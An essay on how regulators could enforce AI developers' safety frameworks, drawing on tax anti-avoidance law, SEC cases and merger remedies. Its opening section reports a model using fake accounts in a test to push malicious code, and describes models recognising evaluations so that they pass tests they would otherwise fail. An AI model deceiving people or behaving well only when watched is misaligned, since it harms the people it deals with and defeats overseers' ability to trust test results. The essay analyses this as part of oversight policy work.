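Test results are becoming weaker evidence because models increasingly show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models knowing they were being evaluated.

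Detecting tests could greatly increase a model's chance of passing them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of situations where it doesn't detect a test, but never when it does. Its chance of passing all of 100 tests would be less than 1 percent if it detected none of them, and 36 percent if it detected 80.

An assessor should ask how often a model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, and compare its test results with records of its behavior in ordinary use. Those records are also incomplete, because monitoring may miss misbehavior and some dangerous situations seldom arise in ordinary use.

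### Safety cases and independent audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as offshore oil and nuclear power use them. Unlike a list of completed tests, a safety case sets out each claim and the evidence for it, so a critic can see why the results matter and which claims the conclusion depends on.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same structure. One of the eight numbered claims in its misalignment section is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, partly because of the results of alignment tests. Another is that safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that hidden misalignment is unlikely, which is weaker if the models recognized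 that they were being tested. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

A safety case can also be mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was meant to identify such dangers. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An assessor of an AI safety case could ask whether preparing it ever led the developer to change a safeguard or postpone a release.

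An independent audit could check whether the evidence in a safety case is accurate and complete. The usual objection, which Gallagher raised about Anthropic's compliance framework, is that an audit against a hollow standard produces a clean report. It might even make matters worse, because the public could take it as proof that the models are safe.

Auditors could assess separately whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework would control the risk if followed. The second question is much harder because experts disagree about which safeguards are enough, but the auditor could at least say when a framework has no specific safeguard for a serious danger. If the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can end the contract, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor for a fixed term and guarantee its access to staff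 and records and its right to publish an unfavorable conclusion.

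## Setting the standard of judgment, the burden of proof and the penalty

A case may be close even when the evidence is good. For example, a developer may have followed the wording of its framework with mixed motives, and experts may disagree about whether it defeated the framework's purpose. The outcome then depends on how bad an arrangement must be before the assessor may disregard its form, and on who has to prove it. Lawmakers also have to set the penalty for a developer that loses. The United Kingdom has settled these points for tax in unusual detail.

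### The double reasonableness test

The UK calls its GAAR a general anti-abuse rule, which reflects the rule's narrow aim. In 2011 a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended a rule targeting abusive schemes, according to the UK's tax authority (HMRC, 2020). Parliament enacted one in the *Finance Act 2013*.

The rule applies only if a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Such an arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", given the tax rules it relies on. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the law's principles and policy, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

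Lawyers call this British standard the double reasonableness test because the court must decide whether anyone could reasonably think the taxpayer acted reasonably, rather than simply whether the taxpayer did. If sensible, well-informed people would disagree about whether a scheme was reasonable, HMRC loses, even if the judge dislikes the scheme.

The act also lists signs of abuse, such as deductions much larger than the taxpayer's real economic loss, unless Parliament expected that result. Knetsch's deal would have shown this sign, because he deducted $290,570 in interest on a deal that cost him $91,570. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time counts in the taxpayer's favor.

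### From referral to decision

HMRC cannot use the rule on its own authority. It must first ask an advisory panel for an opinion, in a procedure set out in HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2021):

1. After an internal review, a senior HMRC officer sends the taxpayer a notice that describes the arrangement, explains why it seems abusive and proposes a correction.
2. The taxpayer has 45 days to reply. Until 30 days after that, it can also give up the tax advantage, which ends the matter without a GAAR penalty.
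3. If the taxpayer does not give way and the officer is not persuaded, the officer refers the case to the panel. The taxpayer then has 21 days to send the panel further comments.
4. The panel's chair picks three members to consider the case. They decide whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, or say that they don't have enough information to tell.
5. The officer considers their opinion and makes the final decision.

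The three members work only from written submissions and hold no hearings, according to the GAAR Advisory Panel's *GAAR procedures for dealing with referred cases*. Their opinion binds nobody. HMRC may pursue a case after the panel has found for the taxpayer, although it has to consider its reasons carefully. The taxpayer can still go to court, which must take the opinion into account. If HMRC cancels the tax advantage after this procedure, the taxpayer also owes a penalty of 60 percent of the advantage's value.

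One GAAR panel opinion can cover many taxpayers who used essentially the same scheme. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) counted only 19 published opinions, but reported that by 2021 HMRC had sent more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to particular taxpayers.

### The panel's record

Stein (2022) reports in *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* that the panel's first 20 published opinions all favored HMRC. Of the 19 opinions that *Tax Adviser* reviewed, at least 80 percent concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors.

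The exception came on April 26, 2022. A company had lent £10.8 million to its majority shareholder. British law taxes a closely held company on such loans if they are still outstanding nine months after its financial year ends. Shortly before the deadline, the shareholder repaid the company with money borrowed from one of its subsidiaries, according to Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time*.

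The panel agreed with HMRC that this defeated the law's policy and exploited a shortcoming in the law, but still found the arrangement reasonable. It saw no contrived steps. The subsidiary charged a commercial rate of interest, and the loan could itself lead to a tax charge. Above all, Parliament had written rules against recycled loans and left out loans from other companies in the same group. The panel thought this gap too "big and obvious" for the GAAR to fill.

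At least seven later opinions have gone against taxpayers. Two of them, both dated January 30, 2026, concerned people who gave company shares to employee trusts to avoid inheritance tax. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 30 January 2026* (2026) summarizes one, and HMRC published the other in July.

HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) concerns a "dual payments" scheme. Such schemes typically split a worker's pay into a small taxed wage and a second payment labeled as something else, such as a loan. The panel found that neither entering into the arrangements nor carrying them out was reasonable. The referral came under a separate law, *Penalties for enablers of defeated tax avoidance* (2020), which penalizes people who design, sell or otherwise help with failed schemes. A similar AI rule could apply to a consultant who helped several developers get around the same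 safeguard.

HMRC's success is weaker evidence of the panel's strictness than it seems, because HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has every reason to pick clear ones. Critics had expected the panel to be lenient, and Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) warned that the panel's members would tolerate more avoidance than the public does. The published opinions don't support this fear, but they don't rule it out, since HMRC may have dropped cases it expected a panel of tax professionals to reject.

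### A panel for safety frameworks

An equivalent panel for AI would consider developers that had kept to the wording of their commitments. If the wording itself is in dispute, as it was with GPT-5.3-Codex, the assessor has to interpret it first, and a developer that broke it has no need of an anti-abuse rule to lose. For the remaining cases, the panel could answer five questions:

1. What risk was the commitment meant to reduce?
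2. Did the developer achieve that result in some other way?
3. Did it take any step that made little sense except as a way around the commitment?
4. Did it knowingly rely on a gap in the framework?
5. Could a well-informed person still reasonably regard its conduct as a reasonable way to follow the framework?

Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 shows how much the last question protects a developer. It narrowed the company's protection against insiders just before the security standard first applied. Anthropic published the change with a reason, and its staff had disagreed about what the old standard covered, so a panel would probably have found that reasonable people could accept the amendment. It might well have failed a single reasonableness test.

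The panel would also face gaps like the one in the British loan case. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, as long as the developer follows its framework and tells the truth. This omission is big and obvious, and only the legislature could properly fill it.

The British procedure would need changes to suit AI disputes. HMRC says in its guidance that the panel is "not a fact-finding body". That works when both sides agree on what happened and disagree about whether it was abusive, but in AI disputes the facts are often missing. No panel could have judged Google's Deep Think update without knowing which model was running, so a safety panel would need either the power to demand records or an investigator who had already obtained them.

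The procedure is also slow. The taxpayer's 45 days, the officer's 45-day target for a referral and the 21 days for final comments add up to 111 days before the panel has all the arguments. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic published four versions of its policy within 91 days. A safety panel working at the British pace would usually judge a release long after it happened, under a framework that had since changed.

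Choosing members would be difficult too. HMRC's commissioners appoint the British panel, and HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* currently lists six members. Most of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them, or have friends who do. A panel could include members from fields such as aviation safety, who know how organizations evade their own rules, and keep the AI specialists in a minority. It would also need its own staff, whereas HMRC provides the British panel's secretariat.

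### Who has to prove it

In a British court, HMRC has to show both that an arrangement was abusive and that its correction of the tax is just and reasonable. An American taxpayer usually has to prove that the tax authority's assessment is wrong. In Canada, the taxpayer must show that it got no tax benefit or did not act mainly to get one, and the government must show that the arrangement abused the law.

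Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the facts can't be established. OpenAI read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex only if the model had long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI would win if the assessor had to prove that the model had this autonomy, but lose if it had to prove the opposite itself. Putting the whole burden on the assessor would therefore reward developers for not measuring their models' capabilities.

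Putting the whole burden of proof on the developer would also be unfair. Nobody can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability in every situation, and a young company with poor records could lose a case even if it had done nothing wrong. In a suit for penalties under SB 53, the attorney general would normally have to show that a violation more likely than not occurred.

Under a workable compromise, the assessor would first have to point to something that called for an explanation, such as a safeguard loosened just before a release. The developer would then have to produce the relevant records, but the assessor would still have to prove the case on all the evidence. If the developer withheld records or had never run an obvious test, the assessor could count that against it. HMRC similarly expects the British panel, which can't compel either side to answer its questions, to "draw appropriate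 conclusions" from a missing or inadequate reply.

### A penalty that rewards disclosure

When a taxpayer loses under the economic substance doctrine, American law adds a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts on its return, and 40 percent if it did not. For most tax errors, a taxpayer can avoid the ordinary 20 percent penalty by showing reasonable cause. *Codified Economic Substance* (Hodes and Silva, 2026) notes that this defense is not available against the 40 percent penalty. The tax code also rules it out for the 20 percent penalty when a transaction lacks economic substance.

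Removing the defense gives taxpayers less reason to buy a favorable legal opinion. If the defense were available, a taxpayer could pay a law firm to approve a scheme and then offer the opinion as proof of good faith. An AI developer could do the same with a memo that interprets its framework. Disclosure is harder to turn into an empty formality because it gives the authority the facts in time to act on them.

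However, disclosure also makes an audit more likely, which weakens the incentive to disclose. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax. If it fails, the taxpayer owes $12 million if they disclosed it and $14 million if they hid it. A taxpayer who cared only about the expected cost would disclose only if a hidden scheme were at least 86 percent as likely to fail as a disclosed one (12 divided by 14). A larger gap between the penalties, or better detection of hidden schemes, would make disclosure more attractive. British penalties for tax errors depend on both the timing and the quality of disclosure, and good disclosure can sometimes eliminate them, according to Chambers' *Tax Controversy 2026* (2026).

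A law on safety frameworks could go further than the American rule by allowing the good-faith defense only to developers that told the regulator before a release how they were interpreting an ambiguous commitment. Developers that kept their interpretation private would lose the defense and pay the higher rate. OpenAI would fall somewhere between the two, since it published its interpretation in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, but only when it released the model.

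### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains from the violation. For example, an imaginary developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $962 million a week. Its framework calls for another week of testing, and the delay would cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, about $9.6 million.

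A fine of $1 million would not deter this developer even if it were certain to pay. The state would have to prove about ten separate violations to deter it, so the outcome depends heavily on whether a court counts one release as one violation or many. A fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the developer if the chance of paying it exceeded about 0.64 percent.

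The result is sensitive to what the delay costs, as the table shows for the same developer.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Gain from breaking it | Chance of a $1.5 billion fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue for one week | $9.6 million | 0.64% |
| 1% of revenue for six weeks | $58 million | 3.8% |
| 10% of revenue for six weeks | $577 million | 38% |

The calculation also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. If it usually imposed a tenth of that, the chances in the last column would have to be ten times as high, and a fine of that size would not deter the violation in the bottom row.

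Tax penalties are weaker by this measure because they are a percentage of the tax at stake. Under the British rule, a taxpayer who is caught repays the advantage plus 60 percent. Before interest and legal costs, an abusive scheme is therefore profitable on average if the chance of losing the advantage is below 62.5 percent (1 divided by 1.6). A fine based on turnover doesn't shrink with the gain from a particular violation, so it can deter even when detection is unlikely.

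The illustration leaves out several things that matter to a real company. A court could order the company to withdraw the model until it finished the tests, which would take away the gain. This is closer to how the GAAR works, since HMRC cancels the advantage before it adds a penalty. The developer could also lose customers, staff or government contracts after a public finding, and if the model hurt someone, the finding could help the victims sue. But appeals can postpone a fine for years, and being first to market may be worth far more than the revenue from the weeks saved.

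A very large fine can also deter lawful conduct. For the imaginary developer, a 1 percent chance of a mistaken $1.5 billion fine has an average cost of $15 million, which is more than a week's delay would cost. It would therefore delay a release that its framework allowed, only because it could not predict how an assessor would judge it. Some extra caution may be welcome when a model is dangerous, but the same uncertainty would delay harmless releases.

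### The objection from legal certainty

People should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. A test that depends on purpose and reasonableness makes this harder and gives officials room to punish companies they dislike. Judge Eid's dissent in *Liberty Global* reflects a similar concern about leaving too much to courts and the government.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow analyzed the trade-off between rules, which settle what is allowed before anyone acts, and standards, which leave much of that decision until afterward. A requirement to give outside testers ten working days is a rule, while a requirement to give them "adequate time" is a standard. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and enforce because people have to decide what they mean case by case. Rules therefore make more sense for conduct that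 happens often and in much the same way.

Suppose a good rule about testing costs $5 million to research and write, and saves developers and regulators $100,000 each time they apply it. It would have to last for 50 releases to pay for itself. Frontier developers release few models compared with the millions of tax returns people file each year, and the technology may change before the fiftieth release. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports a larger role for standards in AI safety than in most of tax law.

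David Weisbach, another law professor, added a reason specific to avoidance in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Rules usually handle common transactions well and rare ones badly, and taxpayers seek out the rare ones that the rules treat too generously. If lawmakers answer each scheme with another rule, they complicate the law and create new gaps. Backing up the ordinary rules with an anti-abuse standard lets them stay simple. This argument applies to developers that search their frameworks for exceptions, but it does little to help an honest company predict how an official will apply the standard.

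One way lawmakers can reduce that uncertainty is to offer advance rulings. Respondents to a British consultation on offshore tax avoidance broadly supported such rulings, along with more objective tests, according to HMRC's *Personal Tax Offshore Anti-Avoidance Legislation*. A developer could describe a planned release and ask whether its old evaluations were enough. The ruling would protect the developer only if its description was complete and accurate. Regulators would also have to answer within days, which would be hard for an office as new as New York's.

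Safe harbors don't require a reply from anyone. A law could protect a developer's testing from challenge if an independent evaluator had full access to the final model for a fixed period and published its findings. American taxpayers have long asked for a similar list of transactions exempt from the economic substance doctrine, but the authorities have never published one, according to Hodes and Silva. One reason for caution is that any fixed description gives people something new to comply with only on paper. A safe harbor should therefore expire after about a year, and should not protect a developer that hid a known danger from the evaluator.

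Published opinions let other companies learn from each case. The British panel's opinions appear without the taxpayers' names, but Tax Adviser complained that so many similar cases taught advisers little about where the limits are. A safety panel could avoid this by taking borderline cases as well as flagrant ones, and by publishing the cases that developers win. Readers would recognize most developers from the facts, so the panel could hardly keep them anonymous and would need a procedure for removing security details and trade secrets.

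The double reasonableness test also protects companies with a defensible position, because they win, but it lets some real avoidance go unpunished. Waerzeggers and Hillier (2016), in *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)*, recommend targeting blatant, artificial or contrived arrangements without impeding ordinary business, and call the line between the two a matter of degree.

An assessor of AI safety need not apply the same standard for every purpose. A watchdog or auditor could report that a commitment changed nothing whenever the evidence made that more likely than not. A regulator that wanted to impose a fine of 3 percent of turnover could be required to meet the double reasonableness test as well. Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 might then lead to a critical report but no fine, and other developers would learn from the report that a similar amendment would be harder to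 defend.

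## What enforcement achieved in tax, securities and antitrust

Tax, securities and antitrust authorities have enforced rules against compliance that exists only on paper for decades, and researchers and official auditors have measured some of the results, which are mixed. General anti-avoidance rules seem to have made companies pay somewhat more tax, but many American tax penalties were eliminated on appeal. Securities enforcers won simple cases about false claims, lost much of a harder one, and changed their position on crypto after an election.

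### Anti-avoidance rules and the tax companies pay

*The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) is the broadest study of whether a GAAR changes behavior. It uses a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each country that enacted or strengthened a GAAR, the study compares the change in companies' tax avoidance with the change over the same years in countries that did not, then combines ("stacks") the comparisons. Suppose companies' effective tax rate, the share of profit paid in tax, rises from 22 to 25 percent in a country with a new GAAR and from 22 to 23 percent elsewhere. The estimated effect is two percentage points, because the rate would probably have risen by one point anyway.

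Cowx and Kerr found that companies avoided significantly less tax after a country adopted a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). This held for conventional GAARs and rules based on economic substance, and for domestic and multinational companies. The effect was strongest among companies that had previously avoided the most tax. An earlier draft, which used a simpler method on companies in 17 countries from 1998 to 2017, estimated that effective tax rates rose by at least two percentage points. For a company with $500 million in annual profit, that would be at least $10 million more in tax each year. Tax authorities formally invoke GAARs against few companies, so most of this effect is probably deterrence.

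A GAAR's effect is hard to isolate because governments choose when to enact one and often change other tax rules at the same time. China's GAAR took effect on January 1, 2008, as part of a new corporate tax law. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) followed 517 Chinese companies from 2006 to 2010 and found that they avoided less tax after the law took effect, but it attributes the fall to the new legislation as a whole. It also found that having a Big Four auditor, or directors with tax expertise, did less to deter avoidance once the GAAR was in force, so the rule may have partly replaced private monitoring.

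Anti-avoidance rules can also reduce foreign investment. *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, a later paper by Cowx and Kerr, studied GAARs and two narrower kinds of rule, on interest deductions and on prices charged within a corporate group. After a country adopted one of these rules, growth in foreign investment there fell by 7.4 to 13.1 percentage points, depending on the rule. The fall remained when they excluded money that only passes through a country on its way elsewhere, so companies seem to have moved real business. Lower-income countries gained investment relative to richer ones after an international campaign for stricter rules.

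A frontier developer might similarly move its training runs to escape a strict safety law. Moving them helps less if the law covers models sold in its jurisdiction, as the EU's AI Act largely does, because the developer would also have to give up its customers there.

### How the IRS restricted its own doctrine

After Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into statute in 2010, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) made it hard for its examiners to use. From September of that year, examiners needed a senior executive's approval to raise it.

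A directive of July 2011, reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Issues LB&I Directive on Codified Economic Substance Doctrine and Penalties* (2011), set out four steps:

1. The examiner checked for signs that the doctrine probably did not apply, such as a credible business purpose or a real risk of loss.
2. The examiner then looked for signs that it might apply, such as unnecessary steps or a scheme that an outside adviser had sold ready-made.
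3. The examiner answered seven more questions, including whether another legal argument fitted the case better.
4. The examiner, with two levels of managers, sent a written request to the executive, who consulted IRS lawyers and gave the taxpayer a chance to respond.

The directive also listed ordinary business choices for which the doctrine was probably inappropriate, such as whether to finance a company with debt or shares. An IRS official later explained that the agency had required executive approval because it was unfamiliar with the doctrine, according to EY's *US IRS will consider applying the economic substance doctrine*. The caution was reasonable because an inexperienced examiner can do a lot of damage by misusing a penalty that allows no good-faith defense.

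On April 22, 2022, the IRS dropped the four steps, the executive approval, the list of ordinary choices and the duty to warn the taxpayer. The Tax Adviser's *Memo removes IRS procedural requirements for economic substance arguments* (2023) explains that examiners now need only their immediate supervisor's approval and the involvement of IRS lawyers. They can also combine the economic substance doctrine with other arguments, whereas the old directive told them to prefer those other arguments. The IRS (2023) added the change to its manual the following year.

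Taxpayers faced a very different risk after the memo, although the statute had not changed. According to Nelson Mullins, the IRS used the doctrine with restraint until 2022 and has since raised it aggressively. In *Patel*, the Tax Court found that taxpayers' premium payments to small insurance companies lacked economic substance and upheld the 40 percent penalty. In *Harty*, which is pending, the IRS seeks the same penalty for a scheme that delayed the tax on a sale but not receipt of the money.

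It is too early to say whether the new policy has reduced avoidance. *Patel* and *Liberty Global* both began before April 2022, so neither is evidence of the memo's effect. An AI regulator would face the same choice the IRS faced in 2010. If it requires senior approval for every case that goes beyond a framework's wording, it will make fewer mistakes, but developers may conclude that it will never bring such a case.

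### Penalties that disappeared on appeal

A penalty deters less if companies expect to have it canceled. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined this in *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019). In fiscal years 2015 to 2017, IRS examiners closed 6,709 examinations of large businesses' returns and proposed accuracy-related penalties in 519 of them, totaling $1.8 billion. These penalties cover understatements of tax in general, on grounds that include negligence and false valuations as well as a lack of economic substance.

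Taxpayers appealed 308 of the 519 penalties to an office within the IRS. By December 2018, the office had finished 195 of the appeals.

| Result of the appeal | Cases | Penalties proposed | Penalties left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 153 | $740.5 million | $0 |
| Reduced | 30 | $26.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Unchanged | 12 | $5.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | 195 | $772.9 million | $8.3 million |

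About 1% of the proposed penalty amount remained after appeal. This figure somewhat overstates the system's weakness, because companies are more likely to appeal weak penalties, and they did not appeal another 211 penalties worth $357 million. Some cancellations were also unavoidable, because if the appeals office decides that a company owed no extra tax, it must also cancel the penalty on that tax.

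Other reasons have more to do with how the IRS prepared its cases. TIGTA reports that the appeals office may drop a penalty because the examiner did not develop the issue enough, because the company has produced new information, or because the IRS might lose in court. The office may also accept that the company had reasonable cause, for example because it relied on professional advice. Economic substance penalties, which allow no such defense, may survive more often, but TIGTA did not count them separately.

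Examiners often failed to consider a penalty. TIGTA sampled 50 returns on which the IRS had charged more than $10,000 in extra tax but no accuracy penalty. In 10, the examiner had not considered a penalty, and in another 10 the examiner had not explained the decision.

The IRS has also mishandled its own paperwork. The law requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, partly so that examiners can't threaten penalties to gain leverage in negotiations. In *LakePoint* (2023), the Tax Court found that an IRS supervisor had backdated an approval and that the agency's lawyers had failed to correct the record promptly. The case concerned a syndicated conservation easement, in which investors claim a large charitable deduction for giving up the right to develop land. The IRS considers many of these deals abusive.

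The IRS then reviewed 1,268 similar cases. According to TIGTA's *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026), it found 13 without valid approval. Seven of them involved backdating, and the IRS gave up more than $68 million in penalties in those cases. TIGTA found six more in which it could not confirm when the supervisor had approved the penalty because documents were missing. The IRS had no policy against backdating, and the employees it disciplined received at most a written reprimand.

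Thirteen cases are about 1 percent of the total, so backdating does not appear to have been routine. But the IRS lost the penalties in those cases whether or not the deductions were abusive. An AI regulator could lose a strong case the same way. It would be wise to require secure digital signatures from the start, which the IRS still doesn't do.

### False claims about using AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had more success against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". These cases are closer to evasion than to avoidance.

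| Company and date of action | What it told customers or investors | What the SEC found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' own data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | It had an AI platform for automated trading | The platform did not exist as described | $310,000 in penalties for two executives |
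| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, no penalty |
| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases automatically | Contract workers did so by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |

The first four settled without admitting or denying the findings. The Delphia case shows how useful routine access can be. The SEC can inspect investment advisers without suspecting a violation, and during a 2021 inspection Delphia acknowledged that it had not built the algorithm it advertised. It kept making similar claims afterward, which made the later case against it much easier.

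Nate was the most serious case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million for a shopping app and, according to prosecutors, told investors that it completed over 90 percent of purchases without human help. They alleged that the real figure was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors, many of them in the Philippines, typed in the orders. They also alleged that he restricted access to the automation figures even inside the company. The risk of prison gives a founder a stronger reason to be honest than a $225,000 fine gives a company.

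All five cases depended on a fact that an investigator could check, such as whether an algorithm existed or who typed the order. Some promises in a safety framework, such as a promise to run a certain test before a release, are equally easy to check. The cases are much weaker evidence that an enforcer could prove safeguards were not "appropriate".

### The case against SolarWinds

A harder case concerned statements about cybersecurity, similar to AI developers' claims about protecting their model weights. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. As many as 18,000 customers had downloaded the compromised updates.

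The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. SolarWinds had said in a Security Statement on its website that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems. Brown had said in an internal presentation in 2018 that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. The SEC had argued that weak cybersecurity broke a law requiring companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls". Engelmayer held that the term refers to financial accounting and does not cover every system that protects a company's assets. He also found that the company's general remarks about security in blog posts and podcasts were too vague for investors to rely on, and that the SEC was judging its early announcements about the attack with hindsight.

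The court let the claim about the Security Statement proceed. The statement made specific promises about passwords and access, and the SEC had pointed to internal documents that contradicted them. But no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent, because the SEC, under new leadership, dropped the case in November 2025. The SEC said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

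Most of the case therefore failed for legal reasons, and the SEC chose to drop the strongest part. Developers could draw the unfortunate lesson from Engelmayer's ruling that vague promises are safer, since SolarWinds got into the most trouble for its most specific ones. A law that requires detail, such as New York's RAISE Act, leaves them less room to be vague.

### Crypto tokens under two administrations

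Crypto tokens show how much the economic reality test can depend on who enforces it. The SEC still uses the 1946 *Howey* test to decide whether a token is an investment contract. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency from 2021 to January 2025, believed that most tokens met the test, and the SEC sued several of the largest trading platforms. In March 2024 a federal judge allowed most of the SEC's case against Coinbase to go ahead.

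The SEC dropped that case in February 2025, a month after the change of administration, and dropped its case against another platform, Binance, in May. Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, has said that most crypto tokens are not securities. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had changed the definition of a security in the meantime.

Judges also disagreed with one another. In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple Labs had sold its token as a security when it sold directly to institutions, but not when it sold to anonymous buyers on exchanges. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same courthouse, rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. Ripple eventually had to pay $125 million, though the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

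Atkins's supporters would call the new policy a correction. They argue that the SEC had stretched an old test and sued companies without first writing rules they could follow. An appeals court partly agreed in January 2025, finding that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal to write such rules. Even so, a company that spent heavily to comply in 2023 could be no better off two years later than rivals that had ignored the SEC. A similar reversal by an AI regulator would do the most harm to developers who had been careful to comply.

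### Structural and conduct remedies in merger cases

Antitrust agencies often allow a merger on conditions, and some have later checked whether the conditions worked. A structural remedy changes who owns what, usually by making the companies sell part of their business to a competitor. With a conduct remedy, the merged company keeps the business but promises certain behavior, such as supplying rivals on fair terms.

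The FTC published the most detailed American review, *The FTC's Merger Remedies 2006–2012*, in 2017. It covered 89 orders and examined 50 of them using sales data and interviews with buyers, competitors and customers. Staff counted a remedy as successful if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years. More than 80 percent of the 50 orders met either this standard or a slightly looser one that allowed for slower recoveries.

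Selling a complete, operating business worked every time. Selling selected assets, such as a few factories or brands, worked about 70 percent of the time in ordinary mergers between competitors. Buyers of selected assets sometimes lacked staff or systems they needed and did not always tell the FTC about their problems.

The comparison with conduct remedies is much less certain. The sample contained only four orders for vertical mergers (between companies at different stages of production), where conduct remedies are most common. All four succeeded, but four cases are too few to show that conduct remedies usually work, and the FTC was evaluating its own decisions. The economist John Kwoka reviewed studies of past mergers and found that prices tended to rise after both kinds of remedy, and more after conduct remedies. Two FTC economists strongly criticized his methods.

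The merger of Live Nation and Ticketmaster shows how enforcement can go wrong. The Justice Department allowed it in 2010, partly because the companies promised not to retaliate against concert venues that used another ticket seller. In 2019 the department said the company had repeatedly broken this promise, and extended the order containing it. In 2024 it sued to break the company up.

Most safety frameworks resemble conduct remedies. The developer keeps full control of its models and promises to use that control carefully, so someone has to keep monitoring the developer. Giving an outside body one of two digital keys needed to release a model would be closer to a structural remedy. The developer could not break its promise without that body's help, though the arrangement's success would still depend on who chose the body and what it knew.

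### Fines for taking control before clearance

Lawyers call it "gun-jumping" when companies combine before the merger review has ended. In January 2025 three American oil companies, XCL Resources, Verdun Oil and EP Energy, agreed to pay $5.7 million, a US record for this offense. XCL and Verdun had agreed in 2021 to buy EP for $1.4 billion. According to the FTC, they immediately took over many of EP's decisions and stopped its plans to drill new wells, at a time when oil was scarce. They also coordinated with EP on dealings with customers. The violation lasted 94 days.

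EP was still a separate company on paper, so the agencies looked at who was making its decisions. They could do so because the contracts gave the buyers the power to approve EP's ordinary business decisions, and the companies' messages showed the buyers using that power. The fine was only 0.4 percent of the purchase price. American law sets a maximum fine per day of violation, just over $53,000 in early 2025, regardless of the deal's value.

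European fines can be far larger, up to 10 percent of a company's yearly turnover. The European Commission fined Canon €28 million over the Toshiba deal that cost Canon and Toshiba $5 million in the United States. In 2023 it fined Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, a record €432 million for buying the cancer-testing company Grail during the Commission's review. The Commission said Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal collapsed, and had considered the profit it might make even if it later had to sell Grail.

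Illumina never had to pay the European Commission's fine over its merger with Grail. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no power to review the merger, because Grail had too little business in Europe, and the Commission withdrew the fine. An enforcer may be unable to collect even a large penalty if the law does not clearly give it authority over the case.

### Conditions for successful enforcement

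Access to internal records made the clearest difference. Since 2016, many countries have required multinationals with revenues above €750 million to tell tax authorities privately how much they earn and how much tax they pay in each country. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country‐by‐Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, estimated that the requirement raised effective tax rates by one to two percentage points. Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) estimated an increase of five to six points for companies near the threshold. Both estimates are increases, but they differ a lot in size, and neither tells us much about the very largest companies.

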